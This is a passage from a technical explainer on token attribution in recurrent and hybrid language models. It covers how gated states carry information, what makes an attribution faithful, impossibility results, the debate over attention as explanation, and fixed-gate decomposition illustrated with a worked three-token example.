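# Token attribution in recurrent models: what makes it faithful, and how to test it without ground truth

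## How recurrent models carry information, and what a token attribution claims

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually outputs a probability for each possible next token. A token attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. People use these scores to check whether a model relied on the right part of a document, or to find the source of a mistake.

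A recurrent model processes tokens in order and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Later tokens weaken or overwrite the information stored from earlier ones, so by the end of a long text only traces of the early tokens remain. Transformers, the other main kind of language model, keep a separate entry for every past token. Many large models released in 2025 and 2026 combine the two designs, so attribution in recurrent layers is now relevant to large, recent models as well as small or old ones.

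### The state and its update

The memory of a recurrent layer is its state. At token $t$ the layer computes a new state $h_t$ from the old one and then produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad y_t = q_t^{\top} h_t$$

The term $u_t$ is what token $t$ writes to the state. The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the old state stays. It is a gate, a quantity that the layer computes from the input to control how much it keeps, writes or reads out. The second equation is the readout, which turns the state into an output.

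If $a_t$ is 0.9 at every step, a token's write keeps about 12% of its size after twenty more tokens. A single $a_t$ close to zero erases nearly everything written before that token. A write that survives may still have no effect on the output for a long time, because $y_t$ depends only on the part of the state that lines up with $q_t$. For example, information stored at token 5 can have no effect until token 300, when the readout vector finally matches it.

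A model stacks dozens of such layers, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector kept for each position. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared what a decoder could recover from the recurrent state and from the residual stream in Mamba models, a recent recurrent family. They looked for concepts that a model needs to reach an answer but does not output. In Mamba-2, the decoder recovered these concepts better from the state on all six task families. On order-of-operations problems, it scored 0.795 from the state and 0.460 from the residual stream, out of a maximum of 1. A decoder's success shows that the information is present but does not show that the model uses it. Still, a method that inspects only the residual stream would miss some of the information these models hold.

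### Three kinds of recurrent layer

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the classic case. In its usual modern form its update is

$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(h_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (LSTM papers usually write $c$ for this state and $h$ for the output.) The forget gate $f_t$ plays the part of $a_t$, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new content $g_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ scales the readout. The layer computes all four from token $t$ together with its own previous output $y_{t-1}$. So the old state enters the update twice, once as the thing to keep and once as an influence on how much to keep. Doubling the old state does not double its share of the new one, and the update is therefore nonlinear in the state.

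Selective state-space models drop that second route. Earlier state-space models applied the same coefficients at every token. They could copy tokens at a fixed spacing but had trouble when the spacing varied, because their update didn't depend on content. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the current input set the coefficients. In Mamba-1 the multiplier on the old state is $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix shared by all tokens and $\Delta_t$ is a step size that depends on the input. As $\Delta_t$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches one and the write approaches zero, so the layer skips the token. Mamba-2 simplifies the multiplier to a single decay factor for each head (a group of channels that share one update), so the state shrinks between writes without changing direction (Liang and Song, 2026, *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*). Both updates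 are linear in the state once the coefficients are set, but they are not linear in the tokens, because the tokens set the coefficients.

Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of state coordinates by an angle that depends on the input. Liang and Song tested this on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The model reached a scaled accuracy of 100% with input-dependent rotations and about 3% without rotation. Rotation complicates attribution because a half-turn reverses the sign of an old write, so the amount of decay is no longer enough to determine how an early token affects the output.

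Delta-rule layers have a matrix as their state, which works as a lookup table from keys to values. Token $t$ supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. In a simple linear-attention layer, the layer adds the new pair to whatever is there, and similar keys begin to interfere. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, describe the remedy step by step: the layer first computes what the memory already returns for the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference. Gated DeltaNet adds an overall decay $\alpha_t$. With the terms collected, its update is

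$$S_t = M_t\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad M_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}), \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Here $M_t$ is the multiplier on the old state, and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the write. For a key of length one, the part of the old state stored along $k_t$ is multiplied by $1-\beta_t$ in addition to the general decay, while the part orthogonal to $k_t$ undergoes only the general decay. The new value completely replaces the old one when $\beta_t = 1$, and half of the decayed old value remains when $\beta_t = 0.5$. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refines Gated DeltaNet by introducing Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each key channel its own decay rate in place of the single $\alpha_t$.

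Given the gates, these updates are also linear in the state, but the multiplier is now a full matrix. With a single decay factor at each step, an old write is scaled by a product of numbers, whose order doesn't matter. Matrix products generally depend on order, so what remains of an old write depends on which keys came after it and in what sequence. A token's write can also be defined in more than one way. It can be the correction, which depends on earlier tokens, or the new value, with the erasure counted as part of the transition. This choice doesn't change the state, but it may change how much credit each token gets.

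### How attention differs

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every past token in the KV cache. At each position, it compares the current query with all the stored keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The output of a single attention layer is therefore a sum with one term for each position. Gu and Dao argue that attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context, while a recurrent model is limited by how well its state summarizes the past.

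Attribution has some of the same difficulty in attention models as in recurrent ones, because both mix information from different tokens. In an attention model, the entry for position 40 comes from token 40 alone only in the first layer. In higher layers, the vector at position 40 already contains information from positions 1 to 39, and a large attention weight on it may reflect any of them. Attention does keep the positions separate, however, so a later token can use the vector at position 40 directly instead of through everything that followed.

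Recurrent stacks also mix information across depth, since the input to an upper layer at token $t$ already contains readouts from the states below. Some designs mix neighbouring tokens even before the recurrence. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published model designs, lists a hybrid from the Korean company Upstage whose Kimi Delta Attention layers include a short convolution spanning four positions. In such a layer, what token $t$ writes to the state depends partly on the tokens just before it.

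### Recurrent layers in current models

Most large models that use recurrence today are hybrids. Recurrent layers do most of the sequence processing, and a smaller number of attention layers can look up individual earlier tokens. Raschka explains that hybrids include attention because a fixed-size recurrent state cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry. The attention layers do not undo the compression in the recurrent layers between them.

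李 (2026) recounts in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* that an early model from the Chinese company MiniMax, with about 15 billion parameters and only recurrent linear attention, came close to matching a transformer. At larger scale, the design had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, so the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-01 had one ordinary attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. The next generation, M2, returned to full attention after the hybrid fell behind on multi-step reasoning. In June 2026, M3 moved to sparse attention, which uses only a selected subset of past tokens.

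Others stayed with recurrence. Kimi (2026) says that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is built on Kimi Delta Attention, and the model card lists 69 such layers out of 93. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the research institute Ai2, presents five hybrids with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so researchers with modest hardware can work with this kind of architecture.

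| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | Kimi |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 (sparse) | 李 |
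| Ling 3.0, 72-layer version | October 2026 | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 | Raschka |
| Olala v1.0 Mini | November 2026 | 29 Mamba-3 | 7 | Raschka |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 80% Gated DeltaNet | 20% | Ai2 |

Most of these models have three or four recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Ling has seven. Nemotron 3 Ultra also has 48 layers that process each position separately. But many of the designs Raschka lists for late 2026 use attention throughout, including GLM-5.4, from the same series as the hybrid GLM-5.3-Flash.

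A hybrid successor to Kimi K3, post-trained from it and released in November 2026, uses sparse attention in all 24 of its attention layers, each of which selects up to 2,048 tokens. A token outside that selection can reach the output only through a recurrent state or through the vectors of other positions. An attribution in a hybrid has to follow both routes. Wang and Reid call their combined reading of state and residual stream in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 incomplete because it left out the attention cache.

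### What a token attribution claims

A token attribution is defined for a chosen output $F(x_1, \dots, x_T)$, a single number that the model computes from $T$ tokens. $F$ might be the log-probability of the next word, or the difference between the model's scores for two candidate words. The attribution assigns a number $\phi_j$ to each token $x_j$. The claim is that token $j$ contributed that much to $F$ on this input and in this model.

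An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, regardless of whether readers find it plausible. Take the text "The keys to the cabinet", and let $F$ be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". An attribution might give +2.0 to "keys" and −0.5 to "cabinet". Most readers would find these scores plausible, because "keys" determines the verb in English grammar. But the whole phrase may have appeared so often in the training data that the model can predict the plural nearly as well from "to the cabinet", in which case the scores would be wrong.

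A token's attribution score is harder to interpret in a recurrent model. By the end of the phrase, the recurrent layers retain only the information about "keys" that remains after three later tokens have updated the state. "Cabinet" may have added its own information to the state, and it may also have set a gate that weakened the trace of "keys". The score of −0.5 for "cabinet" could reflect either effect or both.

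Methods for computing the scores fall into four families. Gradient methods measure how fast $F$ changes with a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and often multiply that rate by the embedding. Occlusion methods remove or replace a token, run the model again and take the change in $F$ as the score. Backward relevance propagation starts with the value of $F$ and works back layer by layer, dividing the amount at each step among that step's inputs until all of it is assigned to the tokens. Forward decomposition splits the model's internal vectors into one part per token and carries these parts forward to the output.

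If $F$ were a plain weighted sum, $F = \sum_j w_j^{\top} x_j$, all four methods could give token $j$ the same score, $w_j^{\top} x_j$, provided that the gradient method multiplies by the embedding and the occlusion method replaces the token's embedding with zeros. In a recurrent model, gates make one token's contribution depend on other tokens, so the methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Do any of the methods' claims hold for models that carry their past in a state, and how could anyone tell without the correct scores for comparison?

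## What it means for an attribution to be faithful

Testing faithfulness requires a definition of it, and for years researchers had no shared one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how researchers in natural language processing evaluated explanations. Researchers tended to use their own tests, and most papers did not name the property being measured. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers still use this distinction, for example in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026).

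An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Some systems include a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar text. Its output may read well, but the training doesn't require it to match the model's actual reasons. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one does the most harm when somebody acts on it. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may give weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

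### Why people cannot grade faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a faithfulness evaluation should not use human judgement of the explanation or gold labels, which are the answers or highlighted words that people supply as correct. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels reflect people's views of what the model should do, but an attribution has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. In "The keys to the cabinet", a grader who rewards a high score for "keys" is checking English grammar, and will prefer the unfaithful attribution if the model actually predicts the plural from "to the cabinet".

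They also reject the more practical test of whether people perform better when they can see the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

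The rule still allows known answers that come from facts about the model, rather than from a reader's opinion of the text as gold labels do. For example, an experimenter can build a task so that a model has to rely on certain tokens, then check the attribution against those tokens.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without human graders, researchers have to test for a consequence that faithfulness should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use.

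Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for two models whose predictions always match. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score each input feature, lists a similar requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores.

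Different networks can compute the same function in different ways. In the parity task, one network could flip a single stored bit each time it reads a one, while another could count all the ones and check at the end whether the total is odd. They would give the same answer on every string but store different information in their states. The two networks should get the same scores if a score measures only how the output depends on the input, but their scores may rightly differ if it measures how information travels through the state.

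The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model. Under this assumption, the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests based on it change the input slightly and check whether the explanation changes sharply while the output stays the same. These tests are hard to run on text because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts.

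Even where small input changes are possible, instability alone does not make an attribution unfaithful, because a jump may be correct. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the inputs 1.00 and 0.99, the first number determines the output, and for 0.99 and 1.00, the second does. The inputs barely differ and the output is 1.00 both times, but a faithful attribution has to switch from the first number to the second. Sarpong and Commey describe the same effect in networks made of linear pieces. The output is continuous where two pieces meet, but its slope can change abruptly, so a gradient that jumps there may be accurate.

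The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps, which colour each token by its score, depend on this assumption. So do erasure tests, which remove high-scoring tokens and measure the change in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field uses the assumption but say they do not necessarily endorse it. Independence is the weaker part, because it fails when a model multiplies two inputs together.

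### Accounting and prediction

A token's score can make two different claims. As accounting, the scores divide up an amount that is already there. They satisfy completeness if

$$\sum_j \phi_j = F(x) - F(x')$$

where $x'$ is a reference input, such as the same text with every embedding set to zero. As prediction, a score says how the output would change if the token changed. For removals, the claim is that for any set $S$ of tokens,

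$$\sum_{j \in S} \phi_j = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus S})$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the tokens in $S$ replaced by their reference values. In a model that just adds up its inputs, the same scores satisfy both equations.

A model that outputs 1 if both "New" and "York" are present and 0 otherwise computes a logical AND, $F = x_1 x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 when its token is present and 0 when it is absent. Removing either token lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both.

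| Scores for "New" and "York" | Sum | Predicted drop without "New" | Predicted drop without "York" | Predicted drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To predict the single removals, each score has to be 1, but the scores then add up to 2, while the model's output is only 1. No other pair of scores predicts all three removals either. The errors are $1-\phi_1$, $1-\phi_2$ and $1-\phi_1-\phi_2$. The sum of the first two minus the third is always 1, so the absolute errors add up to at least 1 whatever the scores are.

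Common methods fall in different rows of the table. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 and 1, as does removing one token at a time. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and multiplies by the distance moved. Starting from an input with neither token, it gives ½ and ½. Sarpong and Commey work through the same function and show that the result also depends on the reference. If the reference already contains the first token, Integrated Gradients gives 0 and 1, because only the second token changes along the way. Both results are calculated correctly, but they measure changes from different starting inputs.

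You, Qu and colleagues (2023) extended the problem to products of more features in *Sum-of-Parts*. They added up the prediction error over every possible removal and computed the smallest total that any set of single-feature scores can reach. Between 2 and 20 features, this minimum nearly doubled with each added feature. The number of possible removals also doubles, so even the best scores leave a moderate average error per removal, around a fifth of the output.

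Adding features to an empty input gives yet another result. Neither "New" nor "York" has any effect alone, so scores of zero for both correctly predict the effect of adding either token and fail only when both are added. You et al. also show that scoring groups of features avoids this problem. A single score of 1 for the pair, subtracted whenever either token is missing, predicts the effect of every removal and adds up to the output, but "New" and "York" no longer have separate scores.

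Products like this are everywhere in recurrent layers, where a gate that depends on a later token multiplies what an earlier token wrote.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much broader result than the AND example, about methods that are both complete and linear. Here, "linear" describes the attribution method, whereas the linearity assumption above is about the model. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives every feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added.

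The theorems have two premises. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its actual value, and the reference must put some weight outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must contain simple piecewise linear functions with any behaviour of interest inside that range. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. The proofs assume continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues state that they would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values.

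Under these premises, any score is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. Suppose a model has one feature, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1, and its output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value. Completeness fixes the feature's score at 1. One such model could rise steadily between the two points, so that a slightly larger input gives a larger output. Another could rise to 1.2 at an input of 0.8 and then fall back to 1, so that a slightly larger input gives a smaller output. Both models give the feature a score of 1, so the score doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

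Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on statistical tests. In the worst case over all models in the class, any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours of the model does no better than a guess that ignores the scores. The limit applies to questions such as whether raising a feature raises the output, and whether the output responds to the feature at all.

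Typical models may behave better than the theorem's worst case, so the paper also looked at averages. In a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign for predicting a small change between 25% and 50% of the time. The paper then tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. None of these networks was a language model, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often the problem would arise for tokens.

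Bilodeau and colleagues limit what a user can infer from complete and linear attributions about changes to the input. Methods that produce such attributions do exist, and their attributions add up correctly. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as proof that no method can have a small set of desirable properties all at once, which is a different theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to that summary, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information.

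Most methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient still gives the right answer for a small enough change, because it measures the effect of such a change. A user with access to the model can also run it on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than some known rate. About 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the question.

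The theorems also do not cover changes that go all the way to the reference, such as replacing one token with the exact reference token. Complete scores can fail for these changes too, as they do for the AND function.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expected negative results of this kind. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and must fail to match the model on some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample to a method will therefore find one. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn and ask for measures of how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It might also be reliable for only some of a model's inputs.

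A degree of faithfulness requires a measure, and Sarpong and Commey describe several that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the reference. Any complete method passes automatically, so for those methods the check can only find errors in the computation. Another measures the response to removing the top tokens. A third, called infidelity, tests the claim of prediction directly:

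$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The first term is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual drop. A lower average squared difference is better.

The best scores depend on which changes the user includes, so a claim that a method is faithful is incomplete without a description of those changes. For the AND function, the best scores are 1 and 1 if the changes remove one token at a time. If removing "New", removing "York" and removing both are equally likely, the best scores are ⅔ and ⅔, which add up to 4/3. If the only change removes both tokens, any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect.

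Sarpong and Commey make the same point about the methods themselves. They find that the scores depend on up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow from it, which perturbations count as nearby, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through the layers. Two methods can give different scores just because they differ in these choices, which reveals nothing about the model. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the choices, along with at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and provide a checklist for doing so.

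### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two papers from 2019 reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Both studied recurrent models in which a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions, produced a state $h_t$ at each word. An attention layer then assigned weights $\alpha_t$ to these states, and the model predicted from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Many researchers displayed the weights as a heat map over the words.

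Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across their datasets, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with the effect of leaving out a word. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

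Jain and Wallace then kept the states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, allowing the output to move by only 0.01 in classification tasks, and the difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the prediction stayed the same. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as medical records that the model classed as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive.

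Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled or optimized these weights separately for each text, detached from the part of the model that computes them, so no actual model produced those heat maps. A 179-word review also has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so alternatives are easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

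They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. Where equal weights work as well as learned ones, we should expect shuffled weights to work too.

In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. They compared these weights with equal weights, weights that the simpler network learned itself, and weights from an adversary, which was a complete model trained to match the original model's outputs while attending to different words.

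| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the learned ones on all four datasets, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. But the table measures accuracy against human labels, so it shows that the weights help another network find the right answer, which is weaker than showing that the LSTM relied on those words.

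The adversary also partly supports Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model that matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention. They accept that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. Under the model assumption, models with matching predictions must reason alike, so the adversary counts against attention. Without that assumption, each heat map may be right about its own model.

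Every state in a bidirectional LSTM can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on $h_t$ is not a weight on word $t$, although both sides treated it as one. For example, the states at "waste" and "was" may both encode the judgement that the film was bad. Moving the weight from one to the other would then change which state supplies the judgement, but not which words it came from. Jain and Wallace suspected this problem, and the higher correlations with the word-by-word encoder are consistent with it. They do not prove it, because the simpler encoder is also closer to linear, and importance measures tend to agree on nearly linear models.

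*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens should use attention when other methods score the inputs directly. The question matters especially for recurrent models, because the state at one token can also contain information from earlier tokens. Suppose a model reads "not good" and puts an attention weight of 0.9 on the state at "good". The weight correctly shows how much of that state enters the weighted sum, but not how much of the state came from "not".

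## Splitting a recurrent state into contributions from each token

If a layer's update is linear in the state, ordinary algebra can split the state at any position into one term per token, and the terms add up to the state exactly. For example, this shows how much of the state at "good" came from "not".

### Unrolling the recurrence

Take the update $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$ with an empty starting state, $h_0 = 0$, and substitute each state into the next:

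$$h_1 = u_1$$
$$h_2 = a_2 u_1 + u_2$$
$$h_3 = a_3 a_2 u_1 + a_3 u_2 + u_3$$

Every step multiplies all the earlier terms by the same gate and adds one new term. After $T$ tokens the state is

$$h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \left(a_T\, a_{T-1} \cdots a_{j+1}\right) u_j$$

where the last token's write has no later gates to pass through. The readout is a weighted sum of the state's entries, so it splits in the same way:

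$$y_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \phi_j, \qquad \phi_j = q_T^{\top} \left(a_T \cdots a_{j+1}\right) u_j$$

In this fixed-gate decomposition, the score $\phi_j$ is what token $j$ wrote to the state, scaled by every later gate and projected onto the readout vector. All the scores come from a single run of the model, without a gradient, and they satisfy completeness relative to an empty state.

The name refers to the gates, which the formula treats as constants. Each gate $a_k$ depends on the tokens, but the formula uses only the value $a_k$ took on this input, so token $k$'s contribution excludes its effect on the gate.

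Delta-rule layers unroll in the same way, with matrices in place of numbers. Writing $M_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$ for what the layer does to the old state at step $t$,

$$S_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \left(M_T M_{T-1} \cdots M_{j+1}\right) \beta_j k_j v_j^{\top}$$

This sum is also exact, but it is not the only exact one. Suppose there is no decay, $\beta = 1$, and two tokens in turn store the value 4 under the same key. If we count a token's write as the new value it stores, the second token's 4 replaces the first one's, so the scores are 0 and 4. If we count the write as the correction to what the memory already holds, the second token's correction is zero, and the scores are 4 and 0. Both pairs add up to 4, and removing either token alone would not change the output, so the output gives no reason to prefer one pair.

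### The same sum as an attention matrix

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied this unrolling to Mamba. A Mamba layer runs its recurrence separately for each channel, which is one coordinate of the vectors passing through the layer. In one channel, token $j$ supplies a single number $x_j$ and writes $u_j = b_j x_j$, where the vector $b_j$ depends on the input. The output at position $i$ is then

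$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = q_i^{\top}\left(a_i \cdots a_{j+1}\right) b_j$$

The numbers $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ form a square table with a row for each output position, a column for each token, and zeros wherever the token comes after the output position. A transformer's attention matrix has the same shape, so Ali and colleagues call this table implicit attention. The table is a way of rewriting what the recurrence computes, and the model never builds it when it runs.

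Unlike attention weights, the entries of the implicit matrix can be negative, and its rows need not add up to one. In a transformer, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on the vectors at those two positions, and other positions affect the weight only through normalization. In Mamba, every token between $j$ and $i$ also affects the entry through the product of gates.

Mamba models also have far more matrices than transformers. A small vision model in the Mamba family has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while Ali and colleagues count three attention heads per layer in a comparable transformer. Nobody can inspect them all by eye, so any usable attribution has to combine them.

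The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. Before it come a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few of its predecessors, and SiLU, a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. After it, an output gate multiplies the result. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, wrote all of these steps as matrices:

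$$y = W\, \tilde\alpha\, Z\, M\, x$$

From right to left, $M$ applies the convolution, $Z$ applies SiLU, $\tilde\alpha$ applies the recurrence and $W$ applies the output gate. Because $\text{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, a diagonal matrix of the sigmoid values reproduces it. Mamba-2 normalizes its output, which adds one more diagonal matrix on the left. The same construction covers Griffin and RWKV, two other gated recurrent designs, although the RWKV formula omits a step that mixes neighbouring tokens.

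A heat map of the recurrence alone can differ a lot from one that includes the layer's extra matrices. Zimerman and colleagues compared heat maps from a vision model with labelled outlines of the object in each image. The full formula classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, and the recurrence alone 72.4%. Leaving out the convolution lowered accuracy to 70.0% and leaving out the gate lowered it to 75.1%, but leaving out SiLU lowered it by only 0.3 points. The outlines are human labels, so these scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness, but they still show that the heat maps differ.

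### A worked example: A, R and B

A three-token sequence shows how holding the gates fixed affects the scores. The state is a single number that starts at 0, and the output is its final value. Token A adds 4 to the state, token R multiplies the state by 0.25 and adds nothing, and token B adds 1.

On the sequence A R B, the state goes from 4 to 1 to 2. The fixed-gate score of A is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, because R's gate scales A's write by 0.25. R gets 0 because it wrote nothing, and B gets 1.

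Deleting R changes the output more than deleting A or B does. Without R, the output is 5 instead of 2, so R's deletion effect (the actual output minus the output without R) is $2 - 5 = -3$. A fixed-gate heat map would leave R blank, even though R removed three quarters of what A wrote.

SHAP is based on Shapley scores, which average each token's contribution over all the orders in which the tokens can be added. Token A adds 4 if R has not been added yet and 1 if it has. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A scores 2.5. R changes nothing if it comes before A and subtracts 3 if it comes after, so it scores −1.5. B always adds 1, so it scores 1.

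| | A | R | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-gate score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deletion effect | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley score | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The fixed-gate and Shapley scores both add up to the output of 2, but they give R different scores. R's gate removes 3 of the 4 that A wrote to the state, a loss that requires both tokens. The fixed-gate split subtracts the whole loss from A's score, which falls from 4 to 1, while the Shapley split subtracts 1.5 from each token's score. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equal split of this kind for hybrid models, comparing the actual run with a reference run in which the gates can also differ.

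Read as predictions of what happens when tokens are removed, the two sets of scores fail in different places:

| Tokens removed | Actual drop in output | Fixed-gate prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| R | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| R and B | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The fixed-gate scores are right for five of the seven removals and off by 3 for the other two, which remove R and keep A. The Shapley scores are right for three and off by 1.5 for the other four. The absolute errors add up to 6 for both, but the squared errors, which the infidelity measure uses, add up to 18 for the fixed-gate scores and 9 for the Shapley scores. So which attribution looks more faithful can depend on the error measure, even in a model this simple.

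The fixed-gate scores correctly identify which tokens' writes make up the final state. One unit came from A and one from B. R scores zero because it wrote none of the final state, but it could still have mattered.

### Convolution, SiLU and the LaTIM method

In a real Mamba layer, the number that enters the recurrence at position $s$ depends on a few earlier tokens as well as token $s$, because a convolution mixes them before SiLU is applied. The convolution is a weighted sum, so it can be split into a share for each token. SiLU is nonlinear, so applying it to each share and adding the results generally gives a different number from applying it to the sum. For example, if two tokens contribute 2 and −2, the convolution outputs 0, and SiLU of 0 is 0. Applying SiLU to each share gives about 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52 rather than 0.

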